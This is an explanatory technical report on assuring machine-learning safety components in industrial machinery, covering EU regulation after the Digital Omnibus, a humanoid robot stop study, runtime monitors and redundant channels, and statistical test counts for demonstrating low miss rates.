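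The leak detector is a harder case because it doesn't detect people and, in the earlier example, a separate logic solver stops the compressor. If the supplier follows the narrow reading and assesses its own detector, a market surveillance authority could later disagree and treat the sale as unlawful. Type examination would avoid that risk but cost more and take longer.

### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

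The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was originally going to apply to high-risk AI in machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. On 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. As a result, most of the Act's obligations for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine.

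The obligations will return through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of that regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

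| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on self-evolving behaviour |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses listed in its own Annex III, such as some uses in employment |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's rules for AI in other regulated products, and the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

For more than 18 months, the Machinery Regulation will therefore apply to learned safety components without the additional AI requirements. The notified body can still examine the training data as part of the evidence that a component is safe, but it will have no detailed legal requirements to check the data against.

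EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, points out in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments of the AI component under the AI Act and of the machine. It adds that the practical effect depends on what the Commission puts into the new requirements. The simplification could be modest if the Commission copies the AI Act's text without adapting it to machines.

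The Omnibus also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component serves a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Functions that only assist users, improve performance or automate work don't qualify. But the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers health and safety, so a provider cannot avoid the definition just by describing a person detector as a productivity tool.

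The dispute over frozen models could also affect how the AI Act applies. As adopted in 2024, the Act treats a safety component as high-risk only if the product has to undergo third-party assessment. If a frozen leak detector does not need assessment by a notified body, its supplier could argue that the requirements due in 2028 don't apply to it either.

### The missing harmonised standards

In August 2026, EUROGIP reported that no harmonised standards on AI were available under the Machinery Regulation. The Commission had asked for some in January 2025 in request M/605, which CEN and CENELEC accepted. The request set a deadline of 20 January 2026 for its high-priority documents and remains valid until 2034. The standards for AI safety features are supposed to build on general ones written for the AI Act.

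Until machinery has its own AI standards, the European Union allows manufacturers to rely on the general standards for the AI Act for a presumption of conformity. Those standards are also late. According to IBF Solutions, the Commission cited the first harmonised standard for the Act in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October 2026: EN 18286, on quality management systems for companies that provide AI.

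A camera manufacturer can use EN 18286 to help show that it has a procedure for checking training images, but not that the images include enough people who are crouching or carrying boxes. Following the standard also does not exempt the manufacturer of a person detector from using a notified body, because the standard is not specific to person detectors.

A legal problem unrelated to AI has added to the delay. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about public access to harmonised standards, and the copyright questions that followed held up the citation of European standards based on ISO and IEC texts, which include most of the general machinery standards. By April 2025 CEN and CENELEC had resumed offering some standards for citation, but the rapporteur did not consider the problem fully solved. Even a finished ISO standard on learned sensors might therefore have to wait for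 citation before it gave manufacturers any legal benefit.

### What a certificate covers

At the same meeting, the rapporteur suggested that the committees lacked interest because few machines appeared to use AI-based safety systems. This was an impression of the market, not a count of certificates, so a certifier could still have approved a learned safety function. The notified bodies had also set up a working group on AI-powered safety features, a sign that they at least expected applications.

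When a supplier advertises a product with a learned perception function as certified, the certificate may cover only the computer or a software tool such as TensorRT, not the model.

The certificate may instead cover a conventional safety function around the model. For example, a learned camera might slow a robot early to avoid unnecessary stops, while a certified laser scanner performs the protective stop. The simplest check is whether the certified function would still stop the robot if the model missed every person present. If it would, the certificate is not evidence of the model's accuracy, although the machine may still be safe.

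A certificate for the learned function itself should identify the model version and the conditions in which it is valid, such as lighting, distance and clothing. It should also cite evidence of how often the model misses people. Without these details, plant operators cannot tell whether their site meets the certified conditions.

The change of law will make old and new certificates harder to compare, because type-examination certificates issued under the 2006 directive remain valid until they expire, even after January 2027. For some time, buyers may therefore see two similar cameras, only one of which has been assessed against the new requirements on decision records and software logs.

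### A safety stop for a humanoid robot

An August 2026 study by Ding and colleagues at Siemens in the United States shows how a machine can contain many certified parts and still lack a certifiable safety function. They placed a Unitree G1 humanoid in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell beside a conveyor, where it walked between two workstations to pick up and drop a small cube. The conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

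If somebody breaks the light curtain or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller outside the robot sends a stop command by radio using PROFIsafe, a protocol that detects lost, late or corrupted messages. A program on the robot's own computer receives the command and signals the balancing controller to bring the robot to a standstill. The robot also has a laser-based obstacle stop, but the researchers left it out of the safety argument because nobody had established its reliability.

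They compared this arrangement with a Siemens example of a conventional emergency stop, in which two monitored contactors cut the power. The complete function has a PFH of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹, low enough for performance level e, the highest. The contactors account for 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ of this. The humanoid cell has no contactors, because a walking robot that loses power falls over. It relies instead on the radio link, the receiving program and the balancing controller, and no failure rate exists for the three combined.

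Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap". Once stopped, an ordinary machine stays safe without power or computation, but a humanoid stays safe only while its controller keeps it upright, so the safety function depends on uncertified software. The robot's onboard computer is not safety-rated either. Putting a standard industrial interface on it clarifies the boundary with the balancing controller but makes neither side more reliable.

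The figures from the Siemens example don't fully apply to the rest of the chain, because the example uses an emergency-stop button for detection, whereas the humanoid cell relies mainly on a light curtain with its own failure rate. The researchers acknowledge that they would have to recalculate the values for the devices they installed, and they don't claim a performance level or SIL for the whole system.

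The study breaks the response time into six steps:

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Configuration |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms | Measurement |
| Radio link carries the command | 30–39 ms, or up to 192 ms before a timeout | Configuration and measurement |
| Robot receives the command | 5–20 ms | Measurement |
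| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms | Video measurement |

Ding and colleagues give a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds. But the highest values in the table add up to about 1.27 seconds if the radio link takes the full 192 ms that the timeout allows. The lower total matches the normal radio delay of 39 ms, not the worst case.

This affects where the light curtain has to go. Under ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, the minimum distance is

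S = K × T + C

where K is the approach speed (1,600 mm per second for a walking person), T is the total stopping time, and C is an allowance for how far a body part can reach through the curtain before it reacts. Without C, the distance is about 1.8 metres for 1.12 seconds and 2.0 metres for 1.27 seconds. Both are more than the shorter side of the cell. The real distance would be greater still if the robot could be walking towards the person when the stop command arrives.

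The researchers also tested what happens when the robot loses contact with the safety controller. They interrupted communication in four ways, such as switching off the access point or disconnecting an antenna, and ran three trials of each. In all 12 trials, the robot reached a stable standing position in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling.

That is encouraging for a demonstration but weak evidence of reliability. After twelve successes in a row, the robot could still fall in up to 22% of such stops, at 95% confidence. The slowest trial also took about 0.1 seconds longer than the timeout and the longest measured standstill time combined, so the timing budget may be slightly too short. The researchers left several other measurements for a later study, including a full curve of stopping distance against speed and the rate of false stops.

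A humanoid that stops too abruptly could lose its balance and be unable to recover, so a faster stop is not always safer. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to complete the step before it can stand still. The distance calculation therefore has to use the slowest stop, which depends on the robot's posture at the time.

The gap would exist even without machine learning, because a balancing controller written entirely by hand would have to keep working after the stop command. If the controller is learned, the manufacturer must also justify its parameters. Ding and colleagues mention a neural network that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes before the robot loses that ability. They accept that this network could reduce the risk but would not by itself provide a certifiable failure rate.

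For now, the study supports keeping people at a distance from humanoids, using barriers and limiting walking speed, because these measures still give some protection if the robot falls. It does not justify letting people work within reach of a humanoid just because other parts of the cell are certified.

### How rail and automotive committees chose differently

The European railway committee has decided not to write new requirements for now. Its draft amendment to EN 50716, the software standard discussed earlier as *Railway Applications*, was open for comment until 26 June 2026. The amendment adds only guidance and clarifications because, according to the committee, there are no mature, widely accepted standards for verifying machine learning in safety-critical uses.

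The committee is not confident that existing or emerging techniques can solve four problems named in the draft: making the training data sufficiently complete and accurate, verifying software whose structure nobody can analyse, validating that the model has learned the right function, and dealing with adversarial attacks and missing causality. The draft is more open to AI as a development tool, for instance to draft documents or prioritise tests. For cloud tools that change over time, it advises developers to record versions and consider keeping local copies, so they can reproduce the results years later.

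The automotive committee chose to set requirements in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers the whole life of an AI system in a vehicle, and its final draft has separate clauses on deriving safety requirements, managing datasets, testing and building an assurance argument. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) had found in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that the sector's standards covered data and the lifecycle less thoroughly than general AI standards did, and ISO/PAS 8800 addresses both.

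A machinery manufacturer could use much of the automotive approach, particularly its treatment of datasets. Carmakers can usually spread the cost of collecting data over many vehicles, but a company that builds 20 packaging machines a year cannot, and would probably have to buy a learned sensor whose supplier has already collected the data. Such a company could more easily follow the railway position, using AI tools in the office and keeping conventional safety functions on the machine.

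## Designs that limit what a learned component can do

A plant can use a learned component that nobody has proved safe if other parts of the system limit the harm its errors can cause. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call this the "safe use of AI". They object to the shift in assurance work towards "safe AI", which means making the model itself safe. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, make a similar case for control systems. They argue that a model constrained enough to be safe loses much of its advantage.

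Clause 10 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists ways to control a model's errors. Its headings on architecture cover detection mechanisms for switching to another system, supervision functions that keep behaviour within safe limits, and redundancy. Other headings cover ways to make the model itself more reliable, such as robust learning. These methods reduce the number of errors but don't limit what each error can do. The document's scope also includes using a conventional safety function to protect equipment controlled by AI.

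| Design | What the conventional part receives | What it decides | SIL claim for the learned component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety function that overrides a learned controller | Readings from its own sensors | Whether to stop the equipment | None |
| Supervisor with fixed limits | The model's output, and often the state of the plant | Whether to pass, change or block the output | None, if every output it passes is safe |
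| Switch to a simple backup | The state of the plant, or signs that the model is unreliable | Which controller acts next | None, if it switches in time in every dangerous case |
| Redundant channels with voting | The verdict of each channel | Whether enough channels call for a trip | None, if the conventional channels meet the SIL alone |

### A safety function that overrides the controller

In an earlier example, a learned controller adjusts a compressor's speed to save energy, while a hard-wired trip with its own pressure sensor stops the motor if the pressure reaches a fixed limit. The trip receives no input from the model, so it works the same way whether the model is well trained, faulty or still learning.

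The controller needs no SIL claim, but testing the trip on a bench is not enough. Engineers must also show that the trip recognises the hazardous state however the controller reached it, and that it stops the compressor in time from the worst state the controller can create. The trip and the controller must not share any component whose failure could disable both, such as a power supply or a pressure sensor.

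The required SIL may change too. IET warns that an AI system can increase the number of demands on a safety system, and therefore the risk of a wrong response. Suppose the trip has a PFD of 0.005 and the old controller caused one demand every five years. The trip would then fail to prevent dangerous overpressure about once in 1,000 years. If the learned controller causes four demands every five years, the same trip would fail about once in 250 years.

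Winther and Fredriksen argue that this arrangement makes AI mainly a reliability problem, because a model that performs badly causes unnecessary shutdowns instead of accidents. To keep shutdowns rare, they add a monitor that returns control to the old controller when the process starts moving toward the trip point. The monitor needs no SIL if the risk assessment already assumes the higher demand rate. But if the plant relies on the monitor to keep demands to one every five years, the monitor is part of the risk reduction and needs its own evidence.

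### Fixed limits on the output

A supervisor, a rule-based layer that the IET compares to a "safety jacket", sits between the model and the equipment. For the compressor, it might allow only speeds between 6,000 and 9,000 revolutions per minute and block any change faster than 50 revolutions per minute each second.

The supervisor fails if its limits are wrong for the current state of the plant. A speed of 9,000 may be harmless with the inlet valve open but damaging with it nearly closed. A series of permitted changes can also be harmful in combination, for example if the model keeps raising and lowering the speed until the pipework vibrates. Engineers therefore have to prove that the supervisor passes only safe outputs in every state of the plant. If the limits depend on the valve's position, the sensor that measures it becomes part of the safety function.

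Tighter limits make a design easier to prove safe but reduce its performance. Winther and Fredriksen point out that a monitor discards any output that breaks its rules, even one that is better than a conventional controller's.

Output limits suit controllers better than detectors. The leak detector has only two outputs, "leak" and "no leak", and both are always permissible, so a fixed range cannot catch a wrong "no leak". Lundteigen adapted the ISO/IEC design to a safety instrumented system for the 2024 SafeSec session and marked the limiting logic "if possible".

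### Switching to a backup

A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks a learned component during operation and can restrict or override it. In a switching design, the monitor transfers control to a simple backup, which may be the plant's old controller or a function that only brings the equipment to a safe state.

Winther and Fredriksen examine a plant with no separate safety function, where the old control logic keeps the process safe. In every control cycle, a monitor chooses whether the AI or the old logic acts next. Together, the monitor and the old logic must ensure safety, and the engineers have to support three claims:

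1. The monitor detects that the system has left its defined bounds and hands over before the system becomes unsafe.
2. The old logic can avoid an unsafe state when it takes over.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the old logic to fail.

The first claim depends on how fast the process changes. Suppose a vessel normally runs at 50 bar and must stay below 60. The learned controller can raise the pressure by up to 0.5 bar per second, and the monitor and backup together need seven seconds to halt the rise. The pressure can climb 3.5 bar in that time, so the monitor has to switch to the backup by 56.5 bar. If the pressure could rise by 5 bar per second, the monitor would have to switch at 25 bar, which is half the normal pressure, so the learned controller would never run.

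The second claim is harder to establish than it looks. The old logic used to control the process all the time and could correct small deviations early, but as a backup it takes over only when the process is already close to its limits.

Winther and Fredriksen accept even a model that keeps learning in service, because the monitor treats it as a black box. This works only if the safety argument does not rely on any assumptions about the model. For example, the figure of 0.5 bar per second must be based on the size of the pump or a valve, not on how the model behaved in tests.

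Switching makes most sense for controllers, because only one can set the compressor's speed at a time. Leak detectors can run side by side, so if the conventional two-out-of-three trip is good enough to take over when the learned detector fails, there is little reason to leave it idle while the learned detector is working.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check the model's inputs and raise an alarm when they don't resemble the training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. One method hides part of an image and uses a generative model trained on ordinary images to fill the gap. If the result differs greatly from the original, the scene is probably unfamiliar. In the compressor hall, new scaffolding in front of a pipe might trigger the alarm.

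A model may still answer correctly when its input is unfamiliar. In *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) distinguish two kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the input looks different but the correct answers follow the same rule, as when dust dims a camera image. In a semantic shift, the rule itself changes, for example if the plant starts to vent a harmless vapour that looks exactly like a leak. Many detectors react more strongly to covariate shifts, which a robust model may handle correctly, so they raise many false alarms.

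Even a seemingly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, because unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose it checks one image a minute, or 525,600 a year, and one in 10,000 is unfamiliar. If the detector recognises 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will raise about 47 correct alarms and 5,255 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be correct.

How much harm the alarms do depends on what they trigger. The plant could not operate if every alarm stopped the compressor. A technician who received every alarm would get more than 14 a day and would soon stop looking closely. An alarm that only suspends the model's early warnings would do little harm, as long as the conventional trip stays in service. Missed alarms also do harm, because the model would assess about five unfamiliar scenes a year without anyone knowing.

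Flehmig and colleagues propose a second layer that explains how the model is responding, so that a person can decide whether an alarm matters. They acknowledge that explanations can mislead. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly influenced an answer, can look much the same for a trained network as for one with random parameters. The two-layer approach has not been tested extensively.

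### A monitor that checks the model's answers

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) check the model's output against a written rule instead. A silent failure is a confident wrong answer that triggers no error message. Their method turns a precisely worded safety rule into a small monitoring program, which they tested on a neural network that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. Under the rule, once the network classifies an object within 30 metres as a pedestrian, it must keep detecting that object with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

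In 100 scenarios with glare, fog, rain or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed silently in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of these. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. The monitor needed less than 0.1% of the network's processor time and under 1 MB of memory, so an industrial controller could probably run something similar.

The samples are small, so with 95% confidence the true detection rate could be anywhere from 79% to 99%, and Yang and Wang calculate that the false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. A plant that had one such scenario a day could therefore have up to 13 false alarms a year.

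A more serious problem is that Yang and Wang counted failures largely by the same rule that the monitor enforces. Catching 29 of 31 is therefore better evidence that the program applies the rule well than that the rule covers real danger. In both missed cases, the network confidently mistook the pedestrian for something else, such as a statue, which the rule did not forbid. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that the network must not label a true pedestrian a statue. A monitor in a real car could not apply this rule, because it would need to have already identified the object as a pedestrian.

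The leak detector would have the same weakness. A rule could require that a plume, once detected, also be detected in the next few images. That would catch a model that stops detecting the plume when steam drifts past the camera, but not one that misclassified the gas as steam from the start.

Yang and Wang acknowledge that they tested only one network and one type of rule, in simulation, and that a monitor is only as good as its specification. They still suggest pairing a network that performs a function at ASIL D, the highest automotive integrity level, with a monitor verified only to a lower level such as ASIL B. This would not be enough if no safety claim can be made for the network itself, because the monitor and the response it triggers would then have to achieve ASIL D alone.

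### Separate monitoring, updating and supervision

In the ISO/IEC design, a supervisory component compares the model's outputs with a safe range, enforces limits and switches to the backup. Flehmig proposed at the SafeSec session to divide and extend this work:

- A monitoring component observes the model's inputs, internal behaviour and outputs, looks for outliers and loss of performance, and reports to the supervisor.
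- The supervisor, who should be a person, decides whether to keep the model in use or fall back on conventional control.
- An updating component retrains and retests the model offline when the supervisor calls for it.

The division prevents the monitor from retraining the model on its own and makes clear who is responsible for a change, but it also slows the system. Flehmig and colleagues say that human review works only where nobody has to decide in real time. If a leak detector has ten seconds to stop a compressor, a supervisor has no time to study the alarm, so a person could oversee the model from day to day but could not be the backup during a leak.

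*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies the architecture to a ship taking on compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks into the closed space around the tank connection, seven small neural networks estimate the leak rate from the first ten seconds of sensor readings. A second model then forecasts how the gas will spread and estimates how uncertain that forecast is. Operators can respond by slowing the transfer or turning up the ventilation.

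Only the conventional emergency shutdown has to meet a SIL. It acts automatically when hydrogen reaches the lower flammability limit, about 4% in air, whatever the forecast. It uses its own sensors, and the models receive copies of the readings. Flehmig and colleagues assign the models to usage level D, but level C seems to fit better, as it did for the advisory leak detector.

The test results support keeping the models out of the safety function. The data came from 22 experiments and 10 simulations of releases in a 5.8-metre channel, few of which involved large leaks. The networks severely underestimated leak rates above 1.0 gram per second, so the forecasts would understate the hazard most in the largest leaks. Across the test data, the forecast hydrogen concentration was off by an average of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points when the second model received the true leak rate.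 An error of 2.5 points is large relative to a limit of 4%, although the average includes errors at much higher concentrations.

The design includes an input guard, which uses simple rules to reject missing or frozen sensor readings, and a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. Flehmig and colleagues have not yet implemented either, so it is unknown how many of the underestimates the guard and monitor would flag. A reassuring forecast could also lead an operator to delay a manual stop. If the original risk assessment counted manual stops as reducing risk, the ship's operator would have to review that assessment.

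### Two channels for the leak detector

The compressor hall could have two channels, either of which can stop the compressor. In this invented example, the learned channel misses 5% of leaks and the conventional one misses 1%. If the channels fail independently, both miss a leak with probability 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or one leak in 2,000. Based only on that probability, the pair would fall in the SIL 3 band, although the conventional channel by itself reaches only SIL 1.

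*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same formula for layers of defence against cyberattacks, with the same condition that the layers must fail independently. In the hall, some conditions will probably defeat both channels. If c is the conventional channel's miss rate, m the learned channel's, and s the share of the conventional channel's misses that the learned channel is certain to miss as well, the joint rate is approximately

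P = s × c + (1 − s) × c × m

| Shared misses (s) | Joint miss rate | One missed leak in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0005 | 2,000 |
| A tenth | 0.00145 | about 690 |
| Half | 0.00525 | about 190 |
| All | 0.01 | 100 |

If only a tenth of the misses are shared, the joint rate nearly triples and moves into the SIL 2 band. Cutting the model's miss rate from 5% to 1% would then lower the joint rate only from 0.00145 to 0.00109, because the shared misses would remain.

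Channels that use separate equipment may not fail independently. Suppose the ventilation runs at full speed during a tenth of all leaks. The extra airflow dilutes the gas, which makes the plume fainter on camera and lowers the concentration at the fixed sensors. At full speed, the learned channel misses 23% of leaks, compared with 3% at other times, and the conventional channel misses 5.5% instead of 0.5%. Their overall miss rates are still 5% and 1%. Even if the channels fail independently at each fan speed, they both miss the same 0.14% of leaks, almost three times the 0.05% given by multiplying their overall miss rates.

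Under IEC 61508, the two miss rates can't simply be multiplied, because these misses are systematic failures. A channel fails whenever the cause is present, so if the same cause affects both channels, they fail together. The 5% and 1% measure how often such causes occurred in two sets of tests, not how often the causes coincide, so an assessor has no basis for multiplying them.

Engineers could instead test both channels on the same leaks and count the leaks that both miss. To support a joint miss rate below 0.0005 with 95% confidence, they would need about 6,000 test leaks with no joint misses, eight times as many as the 748 in the earlier example.

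A more modest claim is easier to support. If the learned channel caught at least half of the leaks that the conventional channel misses, the joint rate would be no more than 0.005. Only leaks that the conventional channel misses count as evidence for this, and engineers would need around 500 test releases to find five. Detecting all five would support the claim with about 97% confidence, as long as they are typical of the leaks it misses. The learned channel would then carry a small part of the SIL claim. Both channels also depend on the same logic solver and valves, and neither can compensate for failures in those.

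The second channel makes false trips more frequent because the two channels' false trips add up. If the conventional channel falsely trips the compressor once in ten years and the learned one does so twice a year, the total rises from 0.1 to 2.1 a year. Even two a year would be a demanding target for a model that makes one decision per second, because it could raise at most one false alarm in about 16 million decisions.

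Requiring both channels to agree would nearly eliminate false trips, but the system would miss a leak whenever either channel did. With independent channels, it would miss 5.95% of leaks, far more than the conventional channel alone. The plant could also wait to trip until the learned alarm has lasted several seconds. This uses part of the ten seconds allowed for detection, and it helps only against brief errors, because a patch of steam that looks like gas will probably still look like gas two seconds later.

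Voting among several learned models does not solve the problem either. Identical copies of a frozen model always give the same output for the same images, so they all miss the same leaks. Models trained separately on the same data can also share a weakness. The seven networks in the hydrogen study started from different random parameters, yet their average still severely underestimated the largest leaks.

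### Where the designs fail

All these designs assume that a simple system can make the equipment safe when it takes over. For a compressor, it can usually cut the power. Some equipment isn't safe without power, like the humanoid robot, which falls over. In a chemical reactor that generates its own heat, stopping the cooling pump or the stirrer could cause an accident. The backup then has to keep controlling the process, perhaps for hours, and engineers have to develop the entire backup controller to the required SIL.

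The designs also fail when only the learned component can perceive the hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, favour guarding AI with simpler systems, but note that such guards are hard to build when perceiving the hazard requires AI. In the compressor hall, any claim about small leaks that never reach a fixed sensor must depend on the model.

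Sometimes the plant's operators can change the surroundings instead. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a car could keep its lane by following a cable in the road. Laying cable is unrealistic for a national road network, but a factory can often add gas sensors, mark fixed routes or put up a fence.

The owner may still prefer the learned component because conventional protection slows production. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) write in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* that AI perception is attractive because conventional safety measures often restrict autonomous machines too much. But if a learned person detector replaces the laser scanner that used to stop the machine, the detector must meet the SIL claimed for the scanner.

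A monitor can itself be a learned component. According to Lundteigen's drawing, ISO/IEC's supervisory component can use AI, and many detectors of unfamiliar inputs are neural networks. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that uses machine learning for a sensor but not for the guards that check whether the system is within its permitted range. The guards need more assurance than the sensor, and machine learning could make their behaviour impossible to verify.

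A learned monitor can still be useful. If it caught 90% of the leak model's misses, it would cut the miss rate from 5% to 0.5%. But to claim that reduction, engineers would have to show that the monitor works on the leaks the model misses, and a monitor trained on the same recordings may miss the same leaks.

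## Validating a learned component before it enters service

If a safety case relies on a leak detector's decisions, the developer has to show before start-up how often the detector will miss a leak. Clause 9 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists five obstacles: nobody can specify the behaviour in advance, engineers cannot separate one behaviour of the model from another, tests cover only a small part of the possible inputs, the model is hard to predict, and conditions drift over time. The proposed remedies are linking the data to the hazard analysis, checking the data and the model, choosing metrics, testing the complete system, and carrying out virtual and physical tests.

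### Operating conditions and data

A test result applies only to conditions like those in the test, so the developer has to define the operating conditions first. IET divides the inputs a model can receive into four sets.

| Set of inputs | Leak detector |
|---|---|
| Everything the software can accept | Any image of the right size, including random noise |
| Inputs expected in normal use | The hall by day and night, with and without steam, at any fan speed |
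| Inputs caused by failures elsewhere | A frozen image or a badly overexposed one |
| Inputs created by an attacker | Video that somebody has altered to hide a plume |

Ordinary software can reject a frozen or overexposed image, so the developer can concentrate the model's training and testing on the second row.

The hazard analysis then determines which data the developer needs. Suppose it finds that a shaft seal is most likely to leak during start-up, when the hall is full of steam. The developer then needs recordings of seal leaks during start-up, even if it already has thousands of recordings of other leaks in clear air. IET warns against writing the requirements to suit the available data. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls for documents showing that the test data contain enough potential accident scenarios and critical situations.

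Engineers can also apply a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to the data. A team uses guidewords such as "less" and "late" to identify possible deviations, then asks what each would cause. For example, if labels mark the start of each leak two seconds late, the model may learn to react two seconds late, using a fifth of the ten seconds allowed. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) rates the method as systematic and broad, but labour-intensive and qualitative.

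AMLAS, a method for assuring machine learning, checks data for four properties. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) describes them as relevance (the data match the place of use), accuracy (the labels are correct), balance (the distribution is appropriate) and completeness (the data cover the operating conditions).

Balancing the data across conditions can help training but distort a test. Suppose the model misses 4 of 400 test leaks in steam and none of 400 in clear air, for an overall miss rate of 0.5%. The estimated miss rate for the plant would be 0.1% if a tenth of real leaks occur in steam, but 0.8% if four fifths do. Nobody knows the true proportion in a hall that has one dangerous leak every five years.

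### Separate training and test data

A leak-detection model can score well on images that resemble its training data and still fail on new leaks. If 1,000 test releases each produce 100 video frames, a random split of the frames would put parts of almost every release in both the training and evaluation sets. The developer should therefore assign each release entirely to one set, and preferably keep releases from the same leak point together.

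The IET recommends sufficient independence between development and test data, and suggests separate teams for development and testing. However, its description of test data allows engineers to fine-tune the model using the test results, which would undermine that independence. Suppose a team trains 20 versions, each of which misses 0.5% of leaks, more than the 0.4% allowed. Each version has a 2.4% chance of detecting all 748 test leaks. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 would do so is 38%. The team could then report a perfect score for a version that misses more leaks than allowed.

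Imrie and colleagues use a stricter arrangement, in which the developers have their own tests and an independent team writes a verification plan that the developers cannot see while they build the system.

### Simulation and physical tests

The developer tests the model first on recordings that were not used to train it, and then in simulation. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates a battery's charge, recommends virtual tests to explore scenarios systematically and find unusual cases. Engineers trace each error to the safety requirements, the data or the model's design, and correct it there. For example, if a simulation of 10,000 leaks showed that most misses occurred with the fans at full speed, the developer would record more leaks in those conditions.

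It is harder to use simulation to show that a model rarely fails. IET points out that synthetic data are only as representative as the model that generated them. If the simulator leaves out steam condensing on a cold lens, a million runs will not reveal the failures this causes. Before counting simulated leaks as evidence, the developer should repeat some of them with real gas and compare the results.

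Physical tests should use the installed version and the complete chain from camera to valves. They can reveal faults that tests of the model cannot, such as a plant network that delays images by three seconds. ISO/IEC also includes an evaluation of how random hardware failures affect the model. Engineers could, for example, change single bits in the stored parameters and check whether the computer detects the change or the model starts to miss leaks.

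### The failure-free test rule

Suppose the detector misses each leak with probability p, and the tests are independent. It detects one leak with probability 1 − p and n leaks in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a miss rate of p or more with 95% confidence, the developer needs enough successes that such a run would have a probability of at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

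To show with 95% confidence that a component's failure probability is below a small value p, the developer needs roughly 3/p independent tests with no failures. This follows from (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where n is the number of tests, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln 0.05 is about −3. For 99% confidence, the number is about 4.6/p.

| Miss rate to rule out | Upper PFD limit of | Tests with no miss, 95% | Tests with no miss, 99% | Tests with one miss, 95% |
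|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | SIL 1 | 29 | 44 | 46 |
| 0.01 | SIL 2 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 0.001 | SIL 3 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |
| 0.0001 | SIL 4 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,437 |

The PFD limits apply to the whole safety function, so a model that gets only part of the budget needs more tests. For the leak detector's share of 0.004, the rule gives the 748 tests used in earlier examples. The table also shows that if the detector detected all 29 test releases in the compressor hall, the developer could claim only that it misses fewer than one leak in ten. These tests are enough to reveal a badly unsuitable model, but not to support SIL 2.

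For continuous operation at a constant failure rate λ, the chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT), so the developer needs about 3/λ hours without failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ. To show a rate below one in a million hours, a single device would have to run without failure for about 3 million hours. A hundred devices could accumulate those hours in less than four years, but hours in which nobody approaches the machine provide no evidence that a person detector works.

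Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give 300,000 hours for the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour. Braband and Schäbe's figure of three million hours for SIL 1, mentioned earlier, is ten times what the rule requires.

### What one miss does to the count

One miss does not prove that the detector is worse than the limit, but it increases the number of tests. The developer now needs the probability of at most one miss to be no more than 5%:

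(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

For the leak detector, the total number of tests rises from 748 to 1,185. The developer should choose the rule before testing. Planning 748 tests and extending the series only after a miss gives a detector with a miss rate of exactly 0.004 two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

Littlewood and Wright (1997) studied this problem in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, after one of them took part in discussions about a nuclear reactor's protection system. The target was 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand (PFD) was below 0.001. Meeting it takes 4,603 demands without a failure, or 6,636 with one failure. The regulator would also insist that engineers remove any fault they found. Littlewood and Wright object to restarting the same test after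 each repair, because a poor system would eventually pass by luck even if the repairs never improved it.

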